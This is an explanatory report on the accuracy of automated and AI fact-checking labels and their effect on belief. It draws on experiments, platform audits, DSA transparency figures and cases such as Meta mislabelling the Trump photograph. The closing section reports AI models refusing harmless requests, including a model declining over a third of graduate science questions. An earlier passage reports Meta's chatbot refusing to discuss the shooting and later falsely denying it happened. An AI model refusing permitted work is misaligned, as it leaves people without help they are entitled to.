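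In a hypothetical example, 900 of every 1,000 headlines are true. A careful labeller marks 90 of the 100 false headlines and, by mistake, 18 of the true ones. Five out of six labels are right, so a reader who disbelieves every labelled headline is usually right to do so. A cheaper automated system then takes over. It marks the same number of false headlines but 180 true ones, so two out of three labels are wrong. A reader who still disbelieves every labelled headline now rejects ten times as many true headlines and gets no extra protection from false ones.

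If the explanation is right, she should eventually give up the rule, but only after she learns that many labels are wrong. Few people look into a story after a warning has put them off it, so her trust could stay too high for a long time.

Some evidence fits the explanation badly. Martel and Rand found that warnings work even on people who distrust fact-checkers, who presumably don't think fact-checkers' labels have a good record. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports that in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), also by Horne, AI labels reduced trust more than labels from other sources did among people with little trust in news organisations. If the explanation were right, AI labels should carry less weight than labels from people, because they have much less of a record.

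Horne and Nevo can reply that people carry the habit over from human labels to AI ones. That is possible, but then their explanation is hard to distinguish from others, such as a general belief that machines are objective. A better test would show one group a series of labels with many mistakes and another group an accurate series, tell the first group which labels were wrong, and check whether that group then follows the next label less than the second group does.

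Horne and Nevo think choosing carefully what to label matters more than trying to label everything that is false, and their advice holds under any of these explanations. In the example, the automated system would be worse than the careful one even if it caught all 100 false headlines.

### ChatGPT as a fact-checker

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested a fact-checker that made many real mistakes. They showed 40 real political headlines, half true and half false, to 2,159 Americans chosen to resemble the population. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. Another group saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, and a third group could click to reveal it. They preregistered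 this part of the study, publishing their plan and predictions before collecting the data.

ChatGPT judged the headlines as follows:

| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The model called 90% of the false headlines "false", but it also called 20% of the true ones "false" and confirmed only 15% of them as true. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts its overall accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong. The model called false and true headlines "false" at the same rates as the automated system in the example above. Because half the headlines in the experiment were false, 18 of the model's 22 "false" verdicts were right. At the same rates, only a third of its "false" verdicts would be right on a feed where nine headlines in ten are true.

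On average, the fact checks did not help. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw them on every headline than in the control group (margin of error −10.0 to +0.9). The result is consistent with no effect or moderate harm, but rules out a sizeable benefit. The difference between willingness to share true and false headlines barely changed.

Six headlines account for about three-quarters of the drop in discernment. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT judged correctly, perhaps because many people already doubted them.

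The results for each verdict are less certain than the average. DeVerna and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and one or two unusual headlines could have produced the result for the "unsure" verdicts. The wording may also matter, because ChatGPT often began these answers with "It is possible that", which a reader could easily take as mild support for the headline.

#### The comparison with human fact checks

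Fact checks written by people did much better. They raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing, mainly because participants believed and shared more of the true headlines.

The comparison between people and ChatGPT is unfair because every human fact check opened with a clear and correct verdict and also told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines, so it could hardly have matched the gain for them. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of clear and accurate fact checks than for the value of human authors. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues added the group that saw human fact checks at reviewers' request, a year after collecting the other data and outside the preregistered plan.

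Letting people choose whether to see the fact checks did not help either. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who chose to read its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. The answer probably did not cause the difference. People may have clicked mainly on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation. DeVerna suggests in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that people may be ignoring accurate information they had asked to see.

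### Newer models that search the web

ChatGPT 3.5 is very old, and the version in the experiment could not look anything up. He and colleagues used GPT-5.1 with live web search. Their 705 American participants rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, discussed each one with the chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbot had to begin its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

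He and colleagues tested whether people would accept corrections from a chatbot whose politics differed from their own. They gave the chatbot either a left-leaning or a right-leaning slant and restricted its news sources to match. In the first study, the researchers assigned the chatbots, and in the second, participants chose one. Despite the slant, the chatbot correctly judged 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones, depending on the slant and the study. The slant had little effect on how much people followed the chatbot. The table shows the average change in trust.

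| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When headlines were true, people followed the chatbot's wrong verdicts about as much as its right ones. They resisted more when it called a false headline true, but their trust in the headline still rose.

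A fallible fact-checker can still be useful. On these figures, a chatbot that is right about 80% of true headlines and wrong about the rest would raise average trust in them by about 0.55 points in the first study (0.8 × 0.93 − 0.2 × 0.96). It would break even on true headlines at about 50% accuracy. Accuracy may be the main reason GPT-5.1 helped people when ChatGPT 3.5 did not. He and colleagues point to the web search, the more recent headlines and the live conversation, whereas DeVerna and colleagues had shown people fixed answers.

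The effects of wrong verdicts are less certain than those of right ones. The chatbot nearly always gave the same verdict on the same headline, so its mistakes were concentrated on a few headlines that may have been unusual in other ways. The experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot.

The verdict "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, by 0.49 and 0.66 points, whereas DeVerna and colleagues found that an unsure answer raised belief. The verdict lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in one study and raised it by 0.19 in the other. "Unverifiable" on its own probably sounds more like a warning than "It is possible that" does. Companies can't assume that an honest statement of uncertainty will leave people's beliefs unchanged.

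#### Fact checks on request

On X, formerly Twitter, people can ask the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post by tagging them in a reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, they found that fact checks by language models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies. Participants' reactions divided along party lines when they knew that a fact check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

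Measuring how often these chatbots are wrong is harder. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a later comparison on 188 posts, where the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. When professionals disagree this often, many of a chatbot's apparent errors are open to dispute. But Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one "true" and the other "false", on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. At least one of them must have given a seriously misleading answer on each of those posts.

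Showing people evidence may be safer than giving them a verdict, because they can notice when the evidence doesn't support the claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a source document. When a language model explained whether the document supported an answer, they worked quickly but relied on the model too much and made more mistakes. When a search tool showed them relevant passages instead, they were about as accurate as people who had the whole document, and faster.

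### AI-written notes on X

X also has Community Notes, a system in which users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only if other users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X began having Grok draft notes in February 2026, which contributors then help to improve. People still control which notes appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

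For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Raters from across the political spectrum found the AI notes more helpful on average.

Raters who were not fully satisfied with a note could tag it with a reason. They called AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones (24.0% versus 22.6% of such ratings), but more often thought an AI note was not needed (36.6% versus 25.7%). This often happened when the AI had mistaken a joke, satire or a personal opinion for a factual claim. Such a note can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true, because it implies that the post's author was making a factual claim.

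The raters act as a filter against bad notes. Only 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones reached the public, although the AI notes were at a disadvantage because X let the AI write only after enough users had flagged a post. But the raters' judgments are opinions, so a mistaken note that appeals to people across the political spectrum could still pass. Li and Bakker did not measure what readers believed after seeing the notes.

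### Calling a genuine video a deepfake

A false label on a video can be especially harmful, since video is often the best evidence that someone said something. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of the EU politician Frans Timmermans talking about the European Green Deal, a set of climate policies. Some participants then read an invented fact check. One version said that the video contained inaccurate statements, and another said that it was a deepfake, a video fabricated with AI to show Timmermans saying things he had never said.

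Both versions of the invented fact check made the video less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 out of 7 without a fact check, 3.84 with the claim that it was inaccurate and 3.78 with the claim that it was a deepfake. In the main experiment, the effect remained three days later. The fact check also made the video less credible to people who didn't read it until three days after watching.

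The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Three groups had seen the video without any fact check before the second part of the experiment, and two of these differed significantly, presumably by chance. People who read the deepfake claim rated the video significantly lower than two of the three groups did, but not significantly lower than the third.

Participants found the deepfake claim less credible than the claim of inaccuracy, yet it did about as much damage. This also counts against the idea that people follow labels because they have learned to trust them. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that any accusation may make people more suspicious of a video, even if they don't quite believe the accusation.

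The false labels had a larger effect on people who cared about climate change, perhaps because they paid closer attention. But the labels did not change support for the Green Deal. Most people probably did not base their views on climate policy on a single video, so they could doubt the video without changing those views. The result might be different for a video that was the main evidence for a claim, such as a recording of a crime.

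The invented fact checks were also longer and more forceful than a typical platform label. The deepfake version accused "the climate lobby" of manipulating the video. A small "AI-generated" tag might do less harm, or it might do more harm because it seems more neutral.

### Taking a wrong label back

It is unclear whether belief recovers when people learn that a label was wrong. Hameleers and Marquart told their participants the truth at the end of the experiment but report no later ratings of the video.

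Research on other kinds of retraction suggests that people would not fully recover from a wrong label after it was corrected. A wrong label is misinformation, and *Comparing the use of open and closed questions* describes a consistent finding, the continued-influence effect, in which false information keeps affecting people's reasoning after a correction. In a typical experiment, participants read a series of messages about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early message suggests a cause, and a later one withdraws it. Participants often keep reasoning from the withdrawn cause, even when they remember the correction.

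The comparison is not exact, because retracting the cause of the fire leaves readers without an explanation for it. After a platform withdraws a label, people can still go back to the original headline or video and judge it on its merits. Recovery could therefore be easier, but lasting suspicion of the item or its publisher could also prevent it.

In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections reduced belief in false headlines, but part of the effect faded before a later test. The corrections that lasted best gave both the false detail and the true one. If this carries over to labels, a platform that has wrongly called a video fake should tell the people who saw the label that the video is genuine, rather than quietly delete the label.

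Many experiments with false labels already end by telling participants which items were true. Researchers could add a few questions immediately afterwards and a week later to measure how much belief in the true items recovers.

### From surveys to real platforms

The surveys may overstate how far people follow a wrong label. Most of these experiments put a verdict directly in front of participants, but many people on a real platform would scroll past it. When DeVerna and colleagues made the fact checks optional, participants opened them for only slightly more than half the headlines. *Fact-check?* cites an analysis of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in which the answers often reached only small audiences. Participants may also guess what a researcher expects and answer accordingly, a problem that Li and Bakker avoided by using ratings from X itself.

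The experiments could also understate the harm in other ways. Someone who sees one wrong label on a video may forget it, but a news site whose accurate stories repeatedly receive warnings could permanently lose readers. Hameleers and Marquart followed people for only three days. The sharing results are based on what people said they would share. DeVerna and colleagues cite evidence that such answers correlate with what people really share, but that correlation isn't enough to estimate how many extra shares a mistake would cause.

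The experiments also can't determine how much harm wrong labels do in total, because that depends on how many there are, and researchers choose the headlines and often the errors. Suppose each wrong label lowers belief in a true item by 12.8 points, as in the study by DeVerna and colleagues. If a platform wrongly labels one true post in five, as ChatGPT 3.5 did, average belief in true posts falls by about 2.6 points. If it wrongly labels one in a thousand, the fall is about 0.01 points, although the people whose posts it mislabels are no better off.

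## Audits and documented errors of platform labels and panels

To measure how often a platform's labels are wrong, researchers have to collect posts from the live platform, decide which ones deserved a label and compare their decisions with the platform's. Few have managed this, partly because platforms rarely let outsiders draw a random sample. The best audits, which cover TikTok, Twitter and Google Search between 2020 and 2024, found that TikTok labelled far too much and that Twitter and Google labelled far too little.

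### TikTok's COVID-19 labels

For *Learn the Facts About COVID-19* (2022), Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou searched TikTok in May 2021 for 26 pandemic-related hashtags and collected about 41,600 videos. Nearly half the videos carried a label, almost always "Learn the facts about COVID-19" or "Learn more about COVID-19 vaccines". TikTok seems to have decided which videos to label largely by hashtag. It labelled 99% of the videos tagged #coronavirus but only 10% of those tagged #mask. People on TikTok often add popular hashtags that have nothing to do with their video, so labelling by hashtag was bound to produce mistakes.

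Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 500 videos and excluded those that were unavailable or not in English. Of the remaining 365, 143 had nothing to do with the pandemic. TikTok had put a COVID-19 label on 33 of those 143 (23%).

For the 222 videos that were about the pandemic, the researchers decided whether each one needed a warning because it contained false claims, harmful behaviour or hateful content. Their counts give this table:

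| | Labelled | Not labelled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a warning | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Harmless | 83 | 102 | 185 |
| All | 103 | 119 | 222 |

Only 20 of the 103 labelled videos needed a warning, a precision of 19%. TikTok labelled 45% of the videos that did not need a warning and missed 46% of those that did. The label was therefore almost useless for judging whether a pandemic video was harmful. The chance of harm was 17% overall, 19% for a labelled video and 14% for an unlabelled one.

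The paper's summary gives false positives as 37.3%, or 83 of all 222 videos. Its discussion section wrongly describes this figure as the share of labelled videos that were harmless, which was 81%. The error makes TikTok's system look much better than it was, and a later paper on Twitter repeats it.

In TikTok's defence, neither label calls a video false, and both work more like context panels. If their purpose was to offer information under any video about the pandemic, 103 of the 136 labelled videos in the sample were correct targets, a precision of 76%. If the purpose was to warn about harmful videos, precision was 15%, counting the unrelated videos as well. One label counted as an error was on a World Health Organization video telling young people that they could catch the virus. A link to more information does no obvious damage there, unless viewers take it as a warning about the video.

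Ling and colleagues did not ask viewers how they interpreted the labels. They report that every harmless video with a label supported the protective measures it discussed, such as masks or vaccines. If viewers read the labels as warnings, TikTok was casting doubt on sound health advice.

The sample was small and came from popular English-language videos. With only 103 labelled videos, the margin of error around the 19% figure spans roughly 13% to 28%. Deciding what needs a warning also takes judgment. The two researchers compared their decisions on 50 videos and agreed less about this than about anything else they coded. One of them then judged the rest alone. Even so, a different judge would have to disagree about dozens of videos for the labels to look accurate as warnings.

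### Twitter's election labels

Twitter's labels around the 2020 American election were more direct. The most common one was "This claim about election fraud is disputed". Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, searched 79 million tweets from 168,126 verified accounts and found 2,244 labelled tweets, including ones these accounts had quoted or shared.

Part of the study compared tweets with the tweets they quoted. In 28 of 122 pairs, both tweets hinted at election fraud but only one had a label. In seven of these pairs, a video made much the same claim as a written tweet. In another pair, the tweets shared the same information in French and English, but only the English one had a label.

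Zannettou chose pairs in which Twitter had labelled only one of the two tweets, which excluded pairs that Twitter treated consistently. The 23% is therefore not a rate of missing labels, and the study has no overall error rate.

Accounts that a program classed as Republican posted 72.8% of the labelled tweets, and accounts it classed as Democratic posted 11.6%. Both sides of the argument about political bias could misuse these figures. Twitter might have been biased, or Republicans might have posted more false claims about an election their candidate had just lost. Someone would have to count the unlabelled false claims on each side to distinguish between these explanations.

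#### How many tweets Twitter missed

Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBRETTA*, came closer to measuring missing labels. Their program extracts claims from tweets Twitter had already labelled and searches for other tweets about the same claims. For the claim that dead people had voted in Michigan, for instance, it searches for tweets containing "michigan", "dead" and "ballot".

The researchers ran the tool on about 4 million tweets with hashtags such as #stopthesteal. It found 101,353 tweets that discussed a claim Twitter had labelled elsewhere, but Twitter had labelled only 4.3% of them. Many of the others didn't need a label because they debunked the claim or joked about it. One of the researchers therefore read 1,500 of the tweets and sorted them into types, sometimes assigning a tweet to more than one.

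| Type of tweet | Number | Share labelled by Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads the claim | 1,198 | 20.1% |
| Repeats a news report or another tweet without comment | 922 | 24.1% |
| Questions or debunks the claim | 122 | 3.3% |
| Satire | 15 | 0% |
| Irrelevant | 59 | 1.7% |

Twitter thus missed about 80% of the tweets that spread a false claim. The real figure was probably higher, because labels were about four times as common in these 1,500 tweets as in the full set. If four-fifths of the full set also spread false claims, Twitter missed about 95% of those tweets.

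When Twitter did apply a label, it was usually on the right tweet. In the sample, it labelled 241 tweets that spread a claim, four that debunked one and one that was irrelevant. This is the reverse of TikTok's record, but the method makes Twitter's labelling look more accurate than it was. The program searched only for claims that Twitter had already labelled, so it was unlikely to find labels on unrelated tweets.

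Twitter also labelled nearly identical tweets inconsistently. Paudel and colleagues found 17,241 pairs of tweets with almost the same wording in which at least one tweet had a label. Both tweets had labels in only 3,857 of those pairs, or 22%. In one pair, both tweets repeated the claim that Joe Biden had boasted of his voter fraud team, but Twitter labelled only the one that named Rudy Giuliani as the source. Someone who saw both could reasonably conclude that Twitter had checked the unlabelled tweet and found it acceptable.

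The implied truth effect should arise in this situation. Twitter also labeled a smaller share of tweets with these hashtags than the break-even point Pennycook and colleagues estimated, though neither Twitter audit measured what readers believed.

Unlabelled tweets also tended to come from accounts with more followers and to get more retweets. The labels could account for some of the difference in retweets, but nobody outside Twitter knew when it had added them. Twitter reported that about 74% of the views of labelled tweets came after it added the label.

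### Google's warnings about search results

Google Search used to show a banner above some results pages saying that they might not contain reliable information. The banner applied to the whole page and did not identify any bad results. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, tested the banner with 1.4 million searches that people had shared as links on social media. They ran all of them in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

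The banner appeared on 0.021% of the searches in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. To judge whether it appeared in the right places, the researchers used website reliability scores from earlier research, which run from 0 to 1, and counted a results page as poor if its sites averaged 0.5 or less. In the first round, 0.83% of the pages were poor, and Google had put the banner on only 0.45% of those.

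By the same standard, most of the banners also look wrong, since only 17.9% of the pages with a banner in the first round were poor. But most banners were on pages that were worse than usual, and a slightly higher cutoff would have counted many more of them as correct. The pages that had a banner in both of the first two rounds averaged 0.54 in the first and 0.63 in the second, well below the overall average of 0.78 but above the cutoff.

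Robertson and colleagues also trained a model on Google's choices to find similar pages. With high confidence, it identified 58 times as many pages as Google had in the first round and 29 times as many in the second. These multiples should be treated with some caution, because the model's 92% precision was measured in a test where pages with banners were far more common than among the 1.4 million searches. The website scores also indicate that Google missed most poor pages, so that finding doesn't depend on the model.

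The banners also appeared inconsistently. In June 2024, the researchers took 301 searches that had once produced a banner and ran each one 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. The banner always appeared for 40 of the searches, sometimes for 90 and never for 166, while five returned no results. Two people who made the same search on the same day could therefore get different results, one with a banner and one without. No search restricted to a particular website produced a banner in any round, even when the site was notorious for false health claims. Anyone who wanted to send people to such a site without a warning could share a link to a search restricted to it.

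Google appears to have dropped the banner around August 2024. The searches that used to produce one still led to pages of similar quality, so better results don't explain the change. A regular user who had learned to look for the banner might have taken its absence as a good sign, but the study did not test this. The searches in the study were not typical of Google searches. They were mainly in English, and people had posted some of them as early as 2006.

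### Error rates from the companies

The companies have far better data than any outsider. Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports in a standard format, covering the second half of 2025, were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

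These figures cover content that platforms removed automatically. They exclude context panels and fact-checking labels, but they are the nearest thing to official error rates. They come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which collected them for the eight largest social media platforms. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave content alone. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught. The last column is calculated from the other three.

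| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
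| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

YouTube's row shows why accuracy is a poor measure. Its system was 98.9% accurate but caught about one in 670 rule-breaking items. If only 1% of videos break the rules, a system that removes nothing is still 99% accurate.

The last column follows from simple bookkeeping. For every item that breaks the rules, a system with precision *p* and recall *r* makes 1 − *r* misses and *r*(1 − *p*)/*p* wrong removals. These are all the errors there are, so if *a* is the accuracy, the share of items that broke the rules must be

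(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *p*)/*p* + 1 − *r*]

For TikTok, this share is 0.082 / 0.085, or about 96%. Almost all the content on which TikTok measured its system apparently broke the rules, unlike the content of an ordinary feed. Facebook's figures imply a share of less than 1%. The two companies therefore measured very different things, and ranking them by accuracy would be meaningless.

Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of items. The precision and recall imply an error rate of at most about 11%, but the accuracy implies 16%. The company may have averaged each figure separately across countries. If other companies did the same, their implied shares are also unreliable, but so is any comparison between the original figures.

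Precision is the most useful of the three for someone whose post has been removed, and most of the platforms report precision above 95%. Even a small error rate means many mistakes at the scale of Facebook, which reported taking 171.8 million actions in the EU in those six months on its own initiative and under its own rules. If 4% were wrong, that would be nearly 7 million. This is only a rough illustration, because the precision figure covers automated removals and the total includes other actions.

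The data may also be unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with a public EU database in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. The researchers found similar discrepancies at all eight platforms but couldn't establish which record was more accurate.

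#### One system, several error rates

A change in definitions can alter a company's reported error rate more than any improvement to its software. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy in its announcement for the first half of 2025, but the standardised report for the second half of the year gave a figure of 91.8%. TikTok also said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half had been "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today, which matches its precision figure. TikTok's system could have got worse during 2025, but the company more likely changed what it was counting.

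Meta's statements differ even more, though their figures are shares of different totals. In January 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two in every ten of its removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, which came to hundreds of billions of items in a quarter.

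Both statements could be true. If people post 300 billion items in a quarter, "less than 0.1%" allows up to 300 million wrong removals. Meta also disclosed that the number of false positives had more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025, an increase that could easily happen without exceeding the 0.1% limit. Someone whose post Meta has removed can't use the newer figure to work out how often removals are wrong.

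### Why appeals don't give an error rate

A company that reverses its own decision on appeal has more or less admitted a mistake. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act. The error rate for all decisions may differ, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and many others accept a decision, don't notice it or don't make the effort to appeal.

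Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 150,000 of the removals and the platform reverses 47,000. The reversal rate is 31%, but the platform has admitted to mistakes in only 4.7% of its removals. The real error rate could be anything above that, depending on how many of the 850,000 removals that nobody appealed were also mistakes.

The 47,000 reversals come from an example by three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, who argue that reversals are still useful as a minimum. If *R* is the number of reversals and *ε* the share of them that weren't real admissions of error, then

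wrong removals ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*

A reversal might not be an admission of error, for example if the user supplied new evidence or the platform restored the post out of goodwill. In the example, the platform had promised that no more than 3% of removals, or 30,000 posts, would be wrong. It broke that promise unless more than 36% of its 47,000 reversals were not admissions. This holds however few people appeal, because more appeals could only add to the number of reversals.

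A low number of reversals doesn't prove that a platform is accurate, however. Users may have given up on appealing, or the platform may be granting fewer appeals, which lowers the count without correcting any mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act doesn't define "accuracy", so a company may calculate it as the share of decisions that it did not reverse. Refusing more appeals would then improve its official accuracy. The law also doesn't require companies to set a target in advance, so there is usually none to hold them to. The paper is purely theoretical and tests no real platform.

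Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta was probably acting against more innocent posts. But without a sample of the posts themselves, nobody outside the company could tell from the appeals whether the share of wrong decisions had risen a little or a lot.

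Independent bodies that settle disputes outside the courts report even higher reversal rates, overturning platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Only people who care a great deal about a decision go this far, so these cases are even less typical than ordinary appeals. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report, but TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that some were overturned by default because the platform never sent the content, rather than because the body found an error. The centre also accepts complaints about posts that a platform left up, as its *Transparency Report* (2026) explains, so its reversals include both wrong removals and failures to remove posts.

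Appeals have a further weakness when applied to labels. The person who posted a genuine photograph may complain about a false label on it, but the thousands who believed the label won't, because they don't know it was wrong.

### How four well-known errors happened

Individual errors can't replace the missing statistics, but they show how labelling systems fail. In each case below, the system did roughly what its designers built it to do.

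#### Matching by topic

YouTube's panel about the September 11 attacks appeared under live coverage of the Notre-Dame fire on 15 April 2019. The company had introduced such panels the year before to counter conspiracy theories, and used software to match them to videos by topic. YouTube admitted that its systems sometimes "make the wrong call" and turned the panels off for live streams of the fire. It didn't say what had triggered them, but the cause may well have been the pictures of a burning tower and crowds watching the smoke.

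Live streams are hard for this kind of system because there is little text to go on and no time for anyone to check the match. An event that has just begun also has no topic of its own yet, so the software can only choose the closest existing one. False claims that the fire was a terrorist attack were already circulating that evening, and the panel could have seemed to support them, but nobody measured whether it persuaded anyone.

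#### Matching by keyword

In 2020 Twitter tried to label tweets that blamed COVID-19 on 5G mobile networks. One version of the theory held that 5G frequencies interfere with how the body takes in oxygen. Twitter's software seems to have matched keywords regardless of the tweet's meaning. Zannettou shows a tweet quoting another, both labeled "Get the facts about COVID-19", apparently because both contained "oxygen" and a form of "frequency", which in one case was "frequently".

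That June, users discovered that posting the two words together made the label appear, and began doing it as a joke. Twitter acknowledged that it had labelled tweets with nothing misleading in them and apologised for the confusion. The jokes show that people had learned to see the label as meaningless, not that they had come to believe something false about oxygen. Their conclusion was sensible, but it could lead them to ignore the label on tweets that deserved it. Zannettou also found a user who, later that year, copied out a labelled tweet about the election, apparently to see whether the copy would get a label too.

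#### Matching near-copies

After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, an Associated Press photograph of Trump with his fist raised and a doctored version in which the Secret Service agents around him were smiling both spread around the world. Fact-checkers working with Meta rated the doctored version as altered. Meta's software then looked for other copies, so that the fact-checkers wouldn't have to rate each one, and also put the "altered" label on some posts of the genuine photograph.

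The mistake is hard to avoid with this method. The software must recognise a picture even after someone has cropped, compressed or recoloured it, so it has to tolerate small differences. But a doctored photograph may differ from the original only in a few small details, such as the expressions on some faces. Its label is more likely to spread to the real picture when the changes are subtle.

Meta initially set its chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting, because early reports of breaking news are often wrong. Some users therefore got a stock reply that it couldn't provide information. In a small number of cases, Meta said, the chatbot later gave wrong answers, including that the shooting had not happened.

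Meta apologised for the label and explained that it was a separate problem from the chatbot's refusal to discuss the event, but to many people the two looked like one policy. Trump accused the company of censorship and of trying to rig the election. Both problems had innocent explanations, a doctored picture in one case and a rule on breaking news in the other, but users had no way of knowing this. They saw a real photograph marked as fake and a chatbot that wouldn't discuss the event. It is not known how many of them came to doubt the photograph itself.

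#### Reading hidden data in the file

Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI" in May 2024. It relied partly on metadata, information stored in an image file that viewers don't normally see. Some editing programs add a marker to the metadata when someone uses an AI tool, and may do so even when the tool only removes a speck of dust. Photographers, including former White House photographer Pete Souza, complained that the label appeared on their real photographs.

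In many of these cases the metadata was accurate, because an AI tool had been used on the file, but the label's wording was misleading. "Made with AI" suggests that a computer created the picture, and the experiments on AI labels show that people readily take even milder wording as a judgment on the content. Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July. In September, for pictures that people had only edited with AI, it moved the label into a menu, where fewer viewers would see it. The photographers' complaints are well documented, but no study measured what their followers believed.

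### What still runs, and what press reports can't show

Several of these systems have ended or changed. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022, and X now relies mainly on Community Notes. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. According to Meta's March 2026 report on its work against disinformation, fact-checkers in the EU still rate content for the company, and "Altered" is still one of the ratings they can give. The Trump photograph error could therefore recur there. YouTube still describes its topical panels to users, so a mismatch like the one during the Notre-Dame fire is also still possible.

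News coverage is a poor guide to how common these errors are. Reporters choose cases that involve famous people or dramatic events, and they don't count the labels that were right. A single fault can also mislabel one post or a million, and companies seldom publish how many posts were affected.

News coverage also favours errors that are easy to recognise, so the best-known ones may be among those that deceived the fewest people. A mistake becomes news only if someone recognises it, and almost everyone knew that Notre-Dame was on fire and that Trump had been shot. A false label on a photograph of a protest in a small town would mislead nearly everyone who saw it, so it would probably never make the news.

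A random sample of labels would avoid these problems, and it wouldn't have to be enormous. An auditor who checked 3,000 random labels and found no mistakes could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrong. Finding posts that should have been labelled but weren't would take much more work, since most unlabelled posts are harmless.

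## How often language-model filters stop harmless requests

Outsiders can write harmless prompts, send them to a chatbot and count the refusals, but they can't draw a random sample of the chatbot's refusals in real use, just as they can't randomly sample a platform's labels. Companies have begun to publish some figures from real traffic.

Two refusal rates reported for Claude Fable 5 differ widely, but both can be right because they measure different parts of the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the earlier Fable 5 refused about one harmless prompt in 10,000. When the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions, the model refused more than a third of them.

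### The model and the filter around it

Some refusals come from the model's training, in which developers give it examples of requests it should decline. The model writes these refusals the same way it writes any other text, and it can draw on the whole conversation when it does. It can also refuse only part of a question, answering the safe part and explaining why it left out the rest.

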